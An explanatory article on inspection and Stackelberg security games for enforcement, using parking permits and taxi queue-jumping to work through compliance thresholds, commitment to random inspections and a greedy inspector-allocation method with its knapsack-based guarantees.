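# Allocating inspections when users choose whether to pay: Stackelberg security games for enforcement

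## What is an enforcement game, and why announce random inspections?

An enforcement game is a mathematical model in which an authority has too few inspectors to check everyone, and people who know this decide whether to obey its rules. For example, a car park might charge 9 dollars for a day's permit and fine drivers 45 dollars for parking without one. The one officer who checks permits there also has other car parks to visit. Each driver can buy the permit, or park without one and hope the officer is elsewhere that day. The owner decides how often the officer comes and whether to tell the drivers beforehand.

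Ticket checks on trains without barriers, inspections of water treatment plants and the verification of arms treaties have the same structure. *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games* (Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone, 2024) reports that New York City issued more than 15 million parking tickets in 2022, worth over 1 billion dollars. The paper studies how to allocate officers, using Stanford University's car parks as its test case.

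### The driver's arithmetic

In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker was late for a student's oral examination at Columbia University and had to choose between paying for a parking lot and parking illegally on the street. He weighed the price of the lot against the chance of a ticket and the size of the penalty, parked on the street, and didn't get a ticket. As he walked to the examination, it occurred to him that the city had probably done a similar calculation and set its inspections based on what drivers like him would do. He told this story in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (Becker, 1992).

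Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, turned this into a general rule. A person commits an offence, Becker proposed, if its expected utility is higher than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a driver who cares only about money, the rule takes one line:

skip the permit if p × 45 < 9, that is, if p < 0.2.

Here p is the inspection probability, the chance that the officer checks the car park on a given day. If the officer comes one day in ten, going without a permit costs 4.50 dollars on average, half the price of a permit. At three days in ten, it costs 13.50 dollars. The two options cost the same at 0.2, the threshold probability. The general formula has an extra term for cases where an officer's presence stops the violation itself, as with queue-jumping. But Becker said many people would not offend even when it was profitable and carried no danger of detection.

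Game theory adds the enforcer's side of the calculation. The enforcer is the player who allocates inspectors, and a user is a person who chooses whether to comply. The enforcer can send the officer, not send the officer, or use a randomised strategy, which sends the officer with some probability. With several car parks, the enforcer chooses a probability for each, and these cannot add up to more than the number of officers, which is its inspection budget. One officer can cover each of five car parks with probability 0.2 by drawing one at random every morning. A user's best response is the choice with the higher expected benefit under those probabilities. In this example, the user should pay if the probability of inspection is above 0.2 and park without paying if it is below 0.2.

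### When neither side moves first

In the simplest version of the problem each side chooses without knowing what the other has chosen. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and serious work on it began in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of treaty inspections. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applied it to ticket checks in Munich, and his formulas carry over to parking. Suppose that checking a car costs the enforcer 5 dollars. The payoffs per user, in dollars, are then:

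| Officer | User | Enforcer, if it keeps the fines | Enforcer, if fines go elsewhere | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| checks | pays | 4 | 4 | −9 |
| stays away | pays | 9 | 9 | −9 |
| checks | skips | 40 | −5 | −45 |
| stays away | skips | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the enforcer keeps the fines, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the officer never checks, nobody buys a permit, and a check would then net 40 dollars. If the officer always checks, everybody buys a permit, and each check loses 5 dollars. In the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, both sides randomise. The officer checks with probability 0.2, which leaves users indifferent between paying and skipping. Users pay with probability 8/9, which leaves the enforcer indifferent too, because a check costs 5 dollars and has a one-in-nine chance of bringing in 45. Per user, the enforcer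 collects an average of 8 dollars from permits and 1 dollar from fines and spends 1 dollar on checks, which leaves it with 8 dollars.

Fines in this equilibrium exactly cover the cost of inspection. In Munich, however, the city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that the actual figures roughly matched the formula for how often to check. He attributed part of the shortfall to habitual fare dodgers, who often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

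Now suppose the fines go to someone else, as they do at Stanford, where the university earns the permit money and the county sheriff's department gets the 45-dollar fines. (The 9-dollar permit is a round number for the example; Stanford's permits run from 1.23 to 35.68 dollars a day.) An inspection now costs the enforcer 5 dollars and brings in nothing. The enforcer is always better off not inspecting, because it earns 9 dollars instead of 4 if the user pays, and earns nothing instead of losing 5 dollars if the user doesn't. Users can work this out, so in the only equilibrium the enforcer doesn't inspect, users don't pay, and the enforcer earns nothing.

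### When the enforcer commits

Suppose instead that the enforcer commits to p, which means fixing it, revealing it and keeping to it, and that users choose afterwards. A game with this order of moves is called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, with the enforcer as the leader and the users as followers. An early paper on inspection games, Maschler (1966), *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, lets the inspector announce a randomised strategy in advance. A later handbook chapter, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), *Inspection games*, treats such leadership as a natural part of the subject.

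The enforcer finds its best announcement by working out how users would best respond to each inspection probability. If it announces 0.1, nobody pays. If it announces 0.21, everybody pays, and it earns 9 − 0.21 × 5 = 7.95 dollars per user. Higher probabilities only add cost, and checking every day would leave 4 dollars. Its best announcement is therefore just above 0.2, which earns about 8 dollars per user.

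An enforcer whose fines go elsewhere now earns 8 dollars instead of nothing. An enforcer that keeps the fines still earns 8 dollars, but all of it now comes from permits, because the one user in nine who used to go without a permit now buys one. With no fines to collect, the officers would look worthless to a treasurer who judged them by fines, even though every permit sale depends on them.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives an abstract game with the same pattern. The leader gets 1 when both players move at the same time, 2 by committing to a single action, and up to 2.5 by committing to an even mixture of two actions. The corresponding payoffs for the car park with outside fines are 0, 4 and 8.

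At an inspection probability of exactly 0.2, a user is indifferent between paying and skipping. If indifferent users skip, 0.201 is a better announcement than 0.21, and 0.2001 is better still, so there is no best announcement. The usual remedy is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader makes its best commitment and indifferent followers choose what suits the leader. The enforcer then announces 0.2 and everyone pays. This kind of equilibrium exists in every Stackelberg game, as Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues explain in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, and the leader can often get the same choice by moving slightly away from the tie. In a single car park, that costs a fraction of a cent. But sharing one officer equally among five identical car parks gives each exactly 0.2 and leaves no capacity to go higher in all five, so whether all their users pay depends entirely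 on the assumption about ties. Adding a cent to the fine would break the tie and make them all pay.

Under this convention, announcing cannot leave the enforcer worse off than moving at the same time as the users. Suppose the leader commits to its strategy from any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The followers' old reply is still a best response, and if they switch to another equally good reply, they do so in the leader's favour. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give this argument for games in general. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, reach a similar result for the whole range of payoffs that a leader may end up with. These results compare commitment only with simultaneous play. An enforcer might prefer to wait, see how many people break the rule, and then act. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment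 versus flexibility in enforcement games*, analyse that choice for cases where enforcement can repair the harm, and find that the value of committing first depends on the circumstances.

Users also need to know less under commitment. In the simultaneous game, a driver has to guess how often the officer will come, which requires knowing what a check costs and who gets the fines. Under commitment, the driver only has to compare 9 dollars with 45 dollars times the published probability of inspection.

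### Why a timetable fails

An enforcer could also commit to a timetable. If the officer comes every Monday, one working day in five, the average inspection rate is still 0.2, but drivers will buy a permit only on Mondays. Over the week, the enforcer collects $9 per user and spends $5, leaving $4, compared with $40 under random checks at the same average rate.

The outcome of the draw has to stay hidden until drivers have decided whether to pay. If the officer drew lots each morning and posted the result at the gate, drivers would pay only on inspection days, as they would under the Monday timetable. Conitzer makes the general point that a leader gains nothing by randomising over which fixed action to commit to, because the follower sees the result before acting.

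People tend to fall into patterns when they make random schedules by hand, so some agencies use software to randomize them. The police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR since 2007 to place road checkpoints and dog patrols. In *Game Theory for Security*, Tambe, Jain and colleagues expect that would-be fare dodgers on the Los Angeles Metro would also spot any predictable pattern.

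### How guarding an airport differs

Much of the mathematics of these schedules was developed for counter-terrorism, where the games are structured differently. A defender with a few guards protects a set of targets. One attacker watches, learns how often guards cover each target, and picks one to strike. Tambe and colleagues give an example with two targets. At either one, the attacker gains 1 if it is unguarded and loses 1 if it is guarded. If the attacker strikes the first target, the defender gets 10 if it is guarded and 0 if it is not; at the second, the defender gets 0 if it is guarded and −10 if it is not. With a single guard, the defender should cover each target half the time. The attacker is then indifferent between the targets and, assuming ties are broken in the defender's favor, strikes the first, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 5. If the defender covers the first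 target slightly more often, the attacker switches to the second, and the defender's expected payoff drops to about −5.

In the model of Jalota and colleagues, large numbers of users each choose whether to pay at their own location, such as a car park. Raising the inspection probability at one location changes behaviour only there, so the locations are linked only by the officers they share. This makes the problem much easier to solve, but the assumption may fail on a real campus, where drivers could avoid an officer by parking two streets away. The model takes its fixed number of officers from security games and its fine from inspection games, which Jalota and colleagues say typically ignore limits on staff.

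A second difference is that security games assume the defender is always better off with a guard at the target under attack, whereas a parking enforcer whose fines go elsewhere gains nothing from catching anybody. The enforcer benefits from checks only when the chance of one leads people to buy permits. This affects whether it can safely assume that users observe its policy. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a broad class of games with one attack on one target, the best strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy if the attacker cannot observe it, so the defender need not know whether the attacker can. When they let the attacker strike several targets at once, this result failed in a relatively large number of their simulated games. It also fails in the car park whose fines go elsewhere, where checking at a rate of 0.2 is the best policy if users know about it but wastes money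 if they do not.

Parking violations, unlike attacks on airports, are also frequent enough to leave records. Poaching is more like parking in this respect. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, describe many poachers who offend repeatedly, do little surveillance first, and leave enough data for rangers to estimate how they choose.

### What commitment requires

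The 8 dollars per user depend on the enforcer keeping to its probabilities and on users being able to learn them.

Keeping to them is hard because once the day's drivers have bought their permits, sending the officer costs 5 dollars and changes nothing that day. The temptation to skip the inspection returns the next morning. Conitzer points out for his own example that merely stating an intention would not work, because the leader would always have a reason to back out and the follower, foreseeing this, would act as if the leader had said nothing. The enforcer needs an arrangement that makes backing out difficult, such as a roster that software draws and managers may not overrule. Paying officers a fixed salary also helps, since keeping them at the station then saves little.

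Users can learn the probabilities from a published figure or from experience. Ordóñez and colleagues argue that, in the long run, offenders can use experience to estimate their chance of meeting a patrol. A commuter who parks 200 days a year would be checked about 40 times if the inspection probability were 0.2. She might not notice, because officers at Stanford read number plates with cameras and a driver with a valid permit gets no ticket. A visitor who comes once can learn the probability only from the notice at the gate. If an enforcer with outside fines raises the inspection probability from 0.1 to 0.25 without announcing it, it spends 75 cents more per user each day and sells no extra permits until drivers find out.

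## When does a user pay, and what does the enforcer maximise?

The car park in the example has one price and one kind of driver. Most enforcers have many places to watch, and the people there differ in how much they gain by breaking the rule and how much harm they do. Jalota and colleagues built their model for this wider case.

### Locations, inspectors and types of user

The enforcer spreads R inspectors over a list of locations. The inspection probability at a location is σ. The parking example used p for this probability, but p has a different meaning from here on. Anyone an inspector catches pays a fine k.

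Users at each location fall into types, and three numbers describe a type:

- Λ, the number of users who belong to it;
- d, what each of them gains by violating the rule;
- p, what it is worth to the enforcer to prevent the whole type's violations.

If 100 drivers use a car park with a 9-dollar permit, Λ is 100 and d is 9 dollars. For an enforcer that cares about permit sales, p is 900 dollars a day.

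The value p can also measure harm. Jalota and colleagues' other main example is a shared-taxi stand where some passengers jump the queue. A jumper's gain d is the time saved multiplied by what that time is worth to him. For Mumbai, they estimate d at 20 rupees, based on a five-minute wait and an average wage of 240 rupees an hour. Here p could be the total extra waiting that the jumpers impose on everyone else, or some multiple of it if the enforcer cares more about people who follow the rules. A well-paid jumper has a larger d than a poor one and is harder to deter, but his p is no larger, because he delays the queue by the same five minutes.

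The enforcer knows all three numbers for every type. If it knows only the odds of each type, the same mathematics works. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a car park's 100 drivers are of one type and a 70 percent chance that they are of another. The enforcer can plan as if it had 30 drivers of the first type and 70 of the second, with the values p scaled in the same way.

Inspections cost nothing extra in this model because the inspectors are already on the payroll, whereas each check cost 5 dollars in the earlier example. The only drawback of visiting one place is losing the chance to visit another.

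The fine is fixed too. Jalota and colleagues prove that, for both of the objectives below, an enforcer always does at least as well with the highest fine allowed, because a higher fine deters people with fewer inspections. Without a ceiling, this leads to absurd policies. With a 9,000-dollar fine, inspecting on one day in a thousand would be enough to get users to buy a 9-dollar permit. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which studies audits of people who game a classification system, likewise finds that an auditor that bears none of the harm of false accusations pushes the audit probability towards zero and the penalty towards infinity. Real fines are modest. Jalota and colleagues put the cost of a speeding or traffic-light violation in California at about 100 dollars.

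### The threshold

A user who violates the rule can expect to gain

(1 − βσ) × d − σ × k.

The new symbol β is the chance that an inspector who is present stops the violation itself. For unpaid parking, β is 0. The car is usually there before the officer arrives, so the driver keeps the 9 dollars even if caught and risks only the fine. For queue-jumping, β is 1, because a passenger can push ahead only when no officer is at the stand.

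Complying counts as zero in this formula, so a user violates the rule if the expected gain is positive and complies if it is negative. It equals zero when d = σ × (k + βd), which gives the threshold probability:

threshold = d / (k + βd).

With a gain of 9 dollars and a fine of 45 dollars, the threshold is 9/45 = 0.2 if β is 0 and 9/54, or about 0.167, if β is 1. The threshold is lower for the queue-jumper because he loses his place as well as paying the fine if he is inspected.

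Under the formula, a jumper pays the fine even if the officer stops him. But someone who spots the officer in time and stays in line pays no fine. He loses nothing by coming to the stand ready to jump, so no inspection probability below 1 would deter him. Setting β to 1 therefore suits cases where jumpers notice the officer too late.

If β is 0 and the permit costs more than the fine, no amount of inspection will persuade a driver to buy it. For a 50-dollar permit and a 45-dollar fine, the formula gives a threshold of 1.11, which isn't a possible probability. Even if the officer came every day, a driver would save 5 dollars a day by paying the fine instead. If β were 1, the threshold would be 50/95, or about 0.53, and it would stay below 1 however large the gain.

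All of Stanford's permits cost less per day than its 45-dollar fine, but their thresholds vary widely. The cheapest permit costs 1.23 dollars a day and has a threshold of 0.027, or one day in 37. The visitor permit costs 35.68 dollars a day and has a threshold of 0.79, or nearly four days in five. One officer could therefore deter unpaid parking at 36 car parks that require the cheapest permit, or at one that requires the visitor permit.

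The formula also gives the highest price that users will pay at a given inspection rate. If an officer checks a car park one day in ten and the fine is 45 dollars, that price is 4.50 dollars. *Incentive-compatible public transportation fares with random inspection* (2022) takes the inspections as given and looks for the highest fares that passengers will still pay honestly.

### Two objectives

Let y be the probability that users of a type violate the rule, so that y is 1 if they all do and 0 if none do. An enforcer with a fine-income objective, which Jalota and colleagues call revenue maximisation, wants to

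maximise the sum of σ × y × k × Λ.

An enforcer with a compliance objective, which they call payoff maximisation, wants to

maximise the sum of p × [1 − (1 − βσ) × y].

Both sums run over every type at every location. The bracket in the second formula is the share of violations that don't happen. A violation goes ahead only if the user attempts it, with probability y, and no inspector stops it, with probability 1 − βσ. Jalota and colleagues write out this objective only for β = 1, as the equivalent problem of minimising the sum of (1 − σ) × y × p. They note that other values of β have analogous forms.

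Both problems have the same constraints:

- each σ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to at most R;
- each y is the users' own best response, the value between 0 and 1 that maximises y × [(1 − βσ) × d − σ × k].

The second constraint is itself a maximisation problem that the users solve, which makes the whole problem a bilevel (two-level) program. The enforcer controls y only through σ.

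### What more inspection buys

A car park and a taxi queue have 100 users each. Every user would gain 9 dollars, in money or time, by breaking the rule. The fine is 45 dollars, and full compliance is worth 900 dollars a day to the enforcer at each place. The table shows the daily value of each objective in dollars.

| Inspection probability | Car park (β = 0): fine income | Car park: compliance value | Taxi queue (β = 1): fine income | Taxi queue: compliance value |
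|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 450 | 0 | 450 | 90 |
| 0.16 | 720 | 0 | 720 | 144 |
| 0.18 | 810 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 0.20 | 900 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 |

Income from fines rises by 45 dollars with each percentage point of inspection until the inspection rate reaches the threshold. Above the threshold everyone complies, and the income drops to zero. An enforcer that maximises income from fines would therefore rather leave an officer at the station than raise a location's inspection rate above its threshold.

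In the taxi queue, compliance value at first rises slowly with the inspection probability. At a probability of 0.16, officers physically stop 16 percent of the jumpers, which is worth 144 dollars. Above 0.167, nobody tries to jump the queue, and the value rises sharply to 900 dollars.

In the car park, compliance jumps at a threshold instead of rising slowly, because officers there don't prevent anything by turning up. With β at 0, the compliance formula reduces to p × (1 − y), which is 0 as long as everyone skips the permit and p once everyone buys it. Inspecting with probability 0.19 sells no more permits than never inspecting, and raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 doesn't sell any more either. With a single type of driver, an enforcer that wants compliance has only two sensible options at each car park, to stay away or to inspect with exactly the threshold probability. It then has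 to choose which car parks to inspect, and the best choice is hard to find.

The highest possible fine income in the car park is 900 dollars, the same as the income from full permit sales, because a driver's expected fine at the threshold equals the price of the permit. Doubling the fine to 90 dollars would leave this maximum unchanged but lower the threshold to 0.1, freeing half of the inspections for use elsewhere.

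### What happens exactly at the threshold

At 0.2, the table shows 900 dollars under both objectives, although nobody buys a permit in one case and everybody does in the other. Drivers are indifferent at that point, and Jalota and colleagues assume they do whatever suits the enforcer, as in any strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Users therefore comply only if σ is above the threshold under the fine-income objective, and if σ is at or above it under the compliance objective. This is only a convention, since real drivers have no reason to change their behaviour when the enforcer's objective changes.

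Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, studied how common such fragile solutions are in games with one leader, one follower and finitely many actions. They fixed the follower's payoffs and drew the leader's at random. They proved that, with probability one, the leader has a single best commitment and, if that commitment is randomised, the follower has another equally good reply that would leave the leader worse off. The usual remedy of moving slightly off the tie still works in almost all games, but they warn against moving too little, since small mistakes by the follower could then do a lot of damage.

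In the car park, inspecting with probability 0.201 makes skipping the permit only 4.5 cents worse than buying it, which few drivers would notice. If drivers ignore differences of up to a dollar, the enforcer has to inspect with a probability above 10/45 (about 0.222) to be sure of selling permits, or below 8/45 (about 0.178) to be sure of collecting fines. In the second case, its income stays below 800 dollars.

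### What the model assumes about users

The model assumes that users know the inspection probabilities exactly. Jalota and colleagues defend this assumption for people who use the same taxi stand every day and can estimate their chance of meeting an officer. They leave imperfect knowledge to future research. People act on the probability they believe, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* makes this explicit for audits that are hidden or that the auditor hasn't committed to.

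*Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal against Diligent Attackers* shows that in zero-sum security games, where one side's loss is the other's gain, a defender who plans for perfectly informed attackers does almost as well as possible against attackers who have made a reasonable number of observations. This result may not carry over to the car park, because the game isn't zero-sum if the fines go elsewhere, and the compliance value depends on which side of a step the drivers' estimates fall.

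For example, suppose each driver counts inspections for 40 days and takes the observed share as the probability. If the true probability is 0.2, about 44 percent of drivers will see fewer than eight inspections and decide not to pay. At 0.25, about 18 percent will make that mistake, or about 4 percent if they watch for 200 days. An enforcer whose users learn from experience must therefore keep the inspection probability above the threshold by some margin, and the margin must be larger where people come less often.

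Users in the model are also risk-neutral, so a one-in-five chance of losing 45 dollars bothers them as much as losing 9 dollars for certain. Many people would rather pay the 9 dollars. If a loss of x dollars feels as bad as x to the power 1.2, the threshold falls from 0.2 to about 0.145. If the power is 0.8, as for someone who prefers to gamble, the threshold rises to about 0.276. An enforcer that wants compliance and sets the inspection probability at 0.2 inspects cautious drivers more often than it needs to, while the gamblers still don't buy permits. An enforcer that wants fines collects none from the cautious drivers at 0.2, because they all buy permits.

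This assumption is easier to repair than the others, because the enforcer needs only each type's threshold, not the reason for it. In the Stanford study by Jalota and colleagues, for example, some drivers always buy a permit, while others have a threshold above 1 and never buy one, which could represent honest mistakes. The enforcer then has to estimate the thresholds from behavioural data, because it can no longer calculate them from prices alone.

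Jalota and colleagues also assume that commuters leave their cars in the same place all day, although on a real campus they could move them. In *Fare Evasion in Transit Networks* (2014), passengers choose a route as well as whether to buy a ticket, so they can avoid inspectors by taking a different route.

The best allocation can change when drivers can walk from another car park nearby. Suppose an enforcer inspects one car park with probability 0.21 and never inspects a second one nearby, and that drivers would accept the extra walk for 2 dollars. Everyone at the first car park would then move to the second and save 7 dollars after allowing for the walk. To keep them at the first, the enforcer has to inspect the second with a probability of about 0.156, which raises the expected fine there to 7 dollars.

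Finally, an inspector in the model catches every violator at the location. Number-plate cameras make this reasonable for parking, but it is more doubtful on public transport. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspectors with and without uniforms, cites earlier research warning that visible checks can make fare evasion look rarer than it is, because passengers avoid the inspectors. Missed violators have the same effect as a lower fine. If an inspection catches only 80 percent of unpaid cars, the expected penalty per inspection falls from 45 to 36 dollars and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

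Another problem arises when an officer can write only a limited number of tickets, because the announced probability of inspection alone no longer settles what drivers do. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) points out that in security games the cost of inspection doesn't grow with the number of attackers. Suppose instead that a parking officer has time for only 20 tickets per visit and comes with probability 0.25. If the other 99 drivers all have permits, a driver without one can expect to lose 11.25 dollars and should buy one. If none of the 100 drivers has a permit, each has only a one-in-five chance of a ticket when the officer comes, so the expected fine is 2.25 dollars and nobody should buy one. Both outcomes are self-sustaining at the same announced probability.

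## How does the greedy method work when users at a place are alike?

An enforcer that knows the threshold at every location still has to decide which locations get its few inspectors. In the greedy method, the enforcer ranks the locations by what a unit of inspection achieves there, then assigns inspectors from the top of the list down until the budget runs out.

Jalota and colleagues first study the case in which all users at a location belong to one type, although the types may differ between locations. In this case, the greedy method finds the best plan for an enforcer that wants fines. For an enforcer that wants compliance, the method can miss the best plan, but with one added check it always achieves at least half as much as that plan would.

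### Collecting fines

Suppose an enforcer has one inspector for three car parks and keeps the fines, which are 45 dollars each. Up to the threshold, each visit to car park A brings in 100 fines, or 4,500 dollars. Each visit to B brings in 3,600 dollars, and each visit to C 2,700 dollars.

The enforcer should therefore start by assigning A an inspection probability of 0.2, its threshold. It then assigns B its threshold of 0.5 and C the remaining 0.3.

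| Car park | Users | Permit price | Threshold | Inspection probability | Fines per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $9.00 | 0.2 | 0.2 | $900 |
| B | 80 | $22.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1,800 |
| C | 60 | $22.50 | 0.5 | 0.3 | $810 |

This comes to 3,510 dollars a day. The permit price does not affect the ranking and only determines how much the enforcer can inspect before drivers start to pay. Starting instead with the car parks that can yield the most fines in total, B (1,800 dollars) and C (1,350 dollars), would use up the whole budget and bring in only 3,150 dollars.

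Jalota and colleagues prove that no plan beats the greedy one. They first rule out all plans that go above a threshold, since the enforcer loses nothing by going back down to it. Under the plans that remain, everyone violates the rule, and the two-level program turns into an ordinary linear program:

maximise the sum of σ × k × Λ,

where each σ lies between 0 and the location's threshold, and all of them together add up to at most R.

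Now suppose that a plan spends some inspection on C while A is still below its threshold. Moving one percentage point of inspection from C to A loses 27 dollars at C and gains 45 at A, so the plan wasn't the best. The same argument works for any two locations with different numbers of users, and every plan except the greedy one can be improved this way. Finding the greedy plan takes little more than sorting the locations by number of users.

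With a budget of 1.2, the enforcer could hold all three car parks at their thresholds and collect 4,050 dollars a day, the most it can get. A second full-time inspector would therefore add 540 dollars a day and spend four days out of five at the station.

### Why the best plan for compliance is hard to find

At a taxi stand (β = 1), compliance value rises slowly up to the threshold and then jumps, so it is worthwhile to concentrate inspections. If two stands are both partly covered, the enforcer can move inspection from the stand with the lower value to the other, without losing anything, until the first has none left or the second reaches its threshold. Jalota and colleagues use this argument to prove that some best plan always has at most one partly covered location, while every other location gets either nothing or exactly its threshold.

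The enforcer then has to choose which locations to cover fully. Three locations allow eight combinations, but 50 allow more than a million billion. Jalota and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

Their proof starts from the partition problem, a classic NP-hard problem that asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with the same total. Take the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, which add up to 20. Turn each number into a taxi stand whose value is the number itself and whose threshold is the number divided by 20, and give the enforcer half an inspector. (The published proof has one more location, but the argument works without it.)

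Fully covering a stand yields 20 per unit of inspection, whatever the stand's size, so half an inspector can yield at most 10. Partly covering a stand yields only the stand's own value per unit, which is at most 8. The enforcer can therefore reach 10 only by using its whole budget on fully covered stands whose numbers add up to exactly 10, such as 2 and 8 here.

The numbers 2, 2, 7 and 9 also add up to 20, but no group of them adds up to 10. The best plan fully covers one of the 2s and the 7, uses the remaining 0.05 on the 9, and achieves 9.45. A fast way to find the best inspection plan would therefore also solve partition problems quickly, because one would only need to check whether the plan reaches half the total.

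### Packing a knapsack

The enforcer's problem resembles packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit. Each location is an item, its threshold is the item's size, and the inspection budget is the knapsack's capacity.

In the 0-1 knapsack problem, each item either goes in whole or stays out. The compliance problem for car parks (β = 0) is a 0-1 knapsack problem, because inspecting a car park below its threshold sells no permits. The greedy method finds the best solution to the fractional knapsack problem, where half an item gives half its value.

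Taxi stands lie between the two. If the threshold is 0.5, going halfway there achieves a quarter of the stand's value instead of half.

The fine causes this shortfall. Without a fine, a queue-jumper would have nothing to lose by trying, so the threshold would be 1. The value would then rise in a straight line with no jump, and the greedy method would be optimal. A higher fine makes the jump larger.

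The problem that Jalota and colleagues describe as a new variant of the knapsack problem is a special case of one that Malaguti, Monaci and colleagues had already studied in *Integer Optimization with Penalized Fractional Values* (2017). In that earlier problem, items can be split, but a fraction x of an item worth p earns only p × x minus a penalty. For a taxi stand, the penalty is (1 − threshold) × p × x. Malaguti and colleagues prove that for penalties of this kind, some best solution splits at most one item, which matches the result for inspections.

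The problem is NP-hard but manageable in practice. Malaguti and colleagues note that computers can solve fairly large 0-1 knapsack problems exactly with moderate effort. If all thresholds are whole thousandths, a computer can go through the car parks one at a time and keep a table of the best value for every amount of inspection used so far. For 448 locations and 30 inspectors, the largest case that Jalota and colleagues simulate for Mumbai's taxi stands, this table has about 13 million entries, which a laptop can fill in seconds. The table becomes too large only if the thresholds have many more digits, and no enforcer knows its thresholds that precisely.

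### The method step by step

For compliance, the greedy method of Jalota and colleagues has five steps:

1. Cap each threshold at the inspection budget. If the budget is too small to reach a location's threshold, count only the value that the whole budget would achieve there.
2. Divide each location's value by its capped threshold, and rank the locations by the result.
3. Go down the ranking and inspect each location up to its capped threshold. The last location gets whatever is left.
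4. Work out the most that the whole budget could achieve at a single location.
5. Keep the better of the two plans.

Suppose one inspector covers three taxi stands, A, B and C, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. Full compliance would save other passengers 30 hours of waiting a day at A, 60 at B and 55 at C. All three thresholds are below the budget, so the first step changes nothing. Dividing the hours saved at each stand by its threshold gives 150, 120 and 110 hours per unit of inspection.

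The enforcer therefore covers A and B fully and has 0.3 left for C, which saves 0.3 × 55 = 16.5 hours and brings the total to 106.5 hours. Covering only the best single stand would save 60 hours, so the enforcer keeps the first plan.

| Plan | Stand A | Stand B | Stand C | Hours saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one inspector | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 106.5 |
| Optimum, one inspector | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 115 |
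| Greedy, two inspectors | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 145 |

The best plan skips stand A, even though A is worth the most per unit, because covering A would leave too little for C to reach its threshold. The greedy plan still achieves 93 percent of the optimum. If these were car parks with the same values and thresholds, the last 0.3 units would achieve nothing, and the greedy plan would achieve 90 out of 115, or 78 percent.

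The comparison with a single location guards against much larger losses. Suppose an officer is available only one day in ten, so the budget is 0.1. One taxi stand has a threshold of 0.001 and a value of 0.11, and another has a threshold of 0.1 and a value of 10. The first stand ranks higher because its value per unit of budget is 110, compared with 100 for the second. Covering it leaves 0.099 for the second stand, just short of its threshold. This plan achieves 0.11 + 0.99 = 1.10, while using the whole budget on the second stand achieves 10.

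The cap in the first step keeps the method from spending the budget on a location whose threshold it cannot reach. Jalota and colleagues give an example with a budget of 0.405 and three locations. Two have a threshold of 0.2 and a value of 1, and the third has a threshold of 0.41 and a value of 2.2. Without the cap, the third location ranks first because it has the highest value per unit, but spending the whole budget there achieves only 0.891. The best single location achieves 1, so the uncapped method achieves 1 overall. With the cap, the third location ranks last, and the enforcer covers the other two and achieves the optimum of 2.011, slightly more than twice as much. (The paper prints 2.11, but its allocation adds up to 0.45, which is over the budget.)

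### Why the method always achieves at least half

Jalota and colleagues prove the half guarantee by comparing the real problem with an easier one, in which the value at each stand rises in a straight line from zero to its full value at the threshold, with no jump. This line is never below the real value, so the best plan for the easier problem achieves at least as much as the real optimum. The easier problem is a fractional knapsack problem, which the greedy method solves exactly.

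For the three taxi stands, the solution to the easier problem covers A and B fully and goes three-fifths of the way to the threshold at C. Its total is 30 + 60 + 33 = 123 hours, more than the real optimum of 115.

This total consists of 90 hours from the fully covered stands and 33 from the last one. The real greedy plan achieves at least 90 hours. The best single-stand plan achieves at least 33, since it could put the whole budget into stand C. The two plans' hours add up to at least 123, so the better plan achieves at least half of that, and therefore at least half of the real optimum. The same reasoning works for any set of locations.

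The greedy method can achieve close to half of the best possible value. Suppose an enforcer has one inspector and three car parks, with thresholds of 0.51, 0.5 and 0.5 and values of 52, 50 and 50. The first has slightly more value per unit of coverage, so the enforcer covers it and has 0.49 left, which isn't enough for either of the others. This achieves 52, although covering the other two would have achieved 100.

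Such large losses happen only with very few inspectors. In the easier problem, the last, partly covered location always receives less than one threshold of inspection, and that inspection yields the least value per unit in the plan. Its share of the total value is therefore no larger than its share of the budget. If an enforcer has ten inspectors and no threshold is above 0.8, the greedy plan falls short of the optimum by less than 8 percent. With two or more inspectors, it achieves at least half the optimum even without the comparison with a single location.

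### One more inspector

Jalota and colleagues also prove that the greedy method with one more inspector does at least as well as the best plan without that inspector. The proof uses the same easier problem, whose solution leaves at most one location partly covered. One more inspector is always enough to finish covering that location, because no threshold is above 1. The greedy plan then gets the location's full value instead of a fraction. With two inspectors at the taxi stands, the greedy method saves 145 hours, compared with 115 for the best plan with one.

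A fraction of an extra inspector, equal to the largest threshold, is enough. If every car park required Stanford's 6.65-dollar permit, an extra officer working about one day in seven would be enough.

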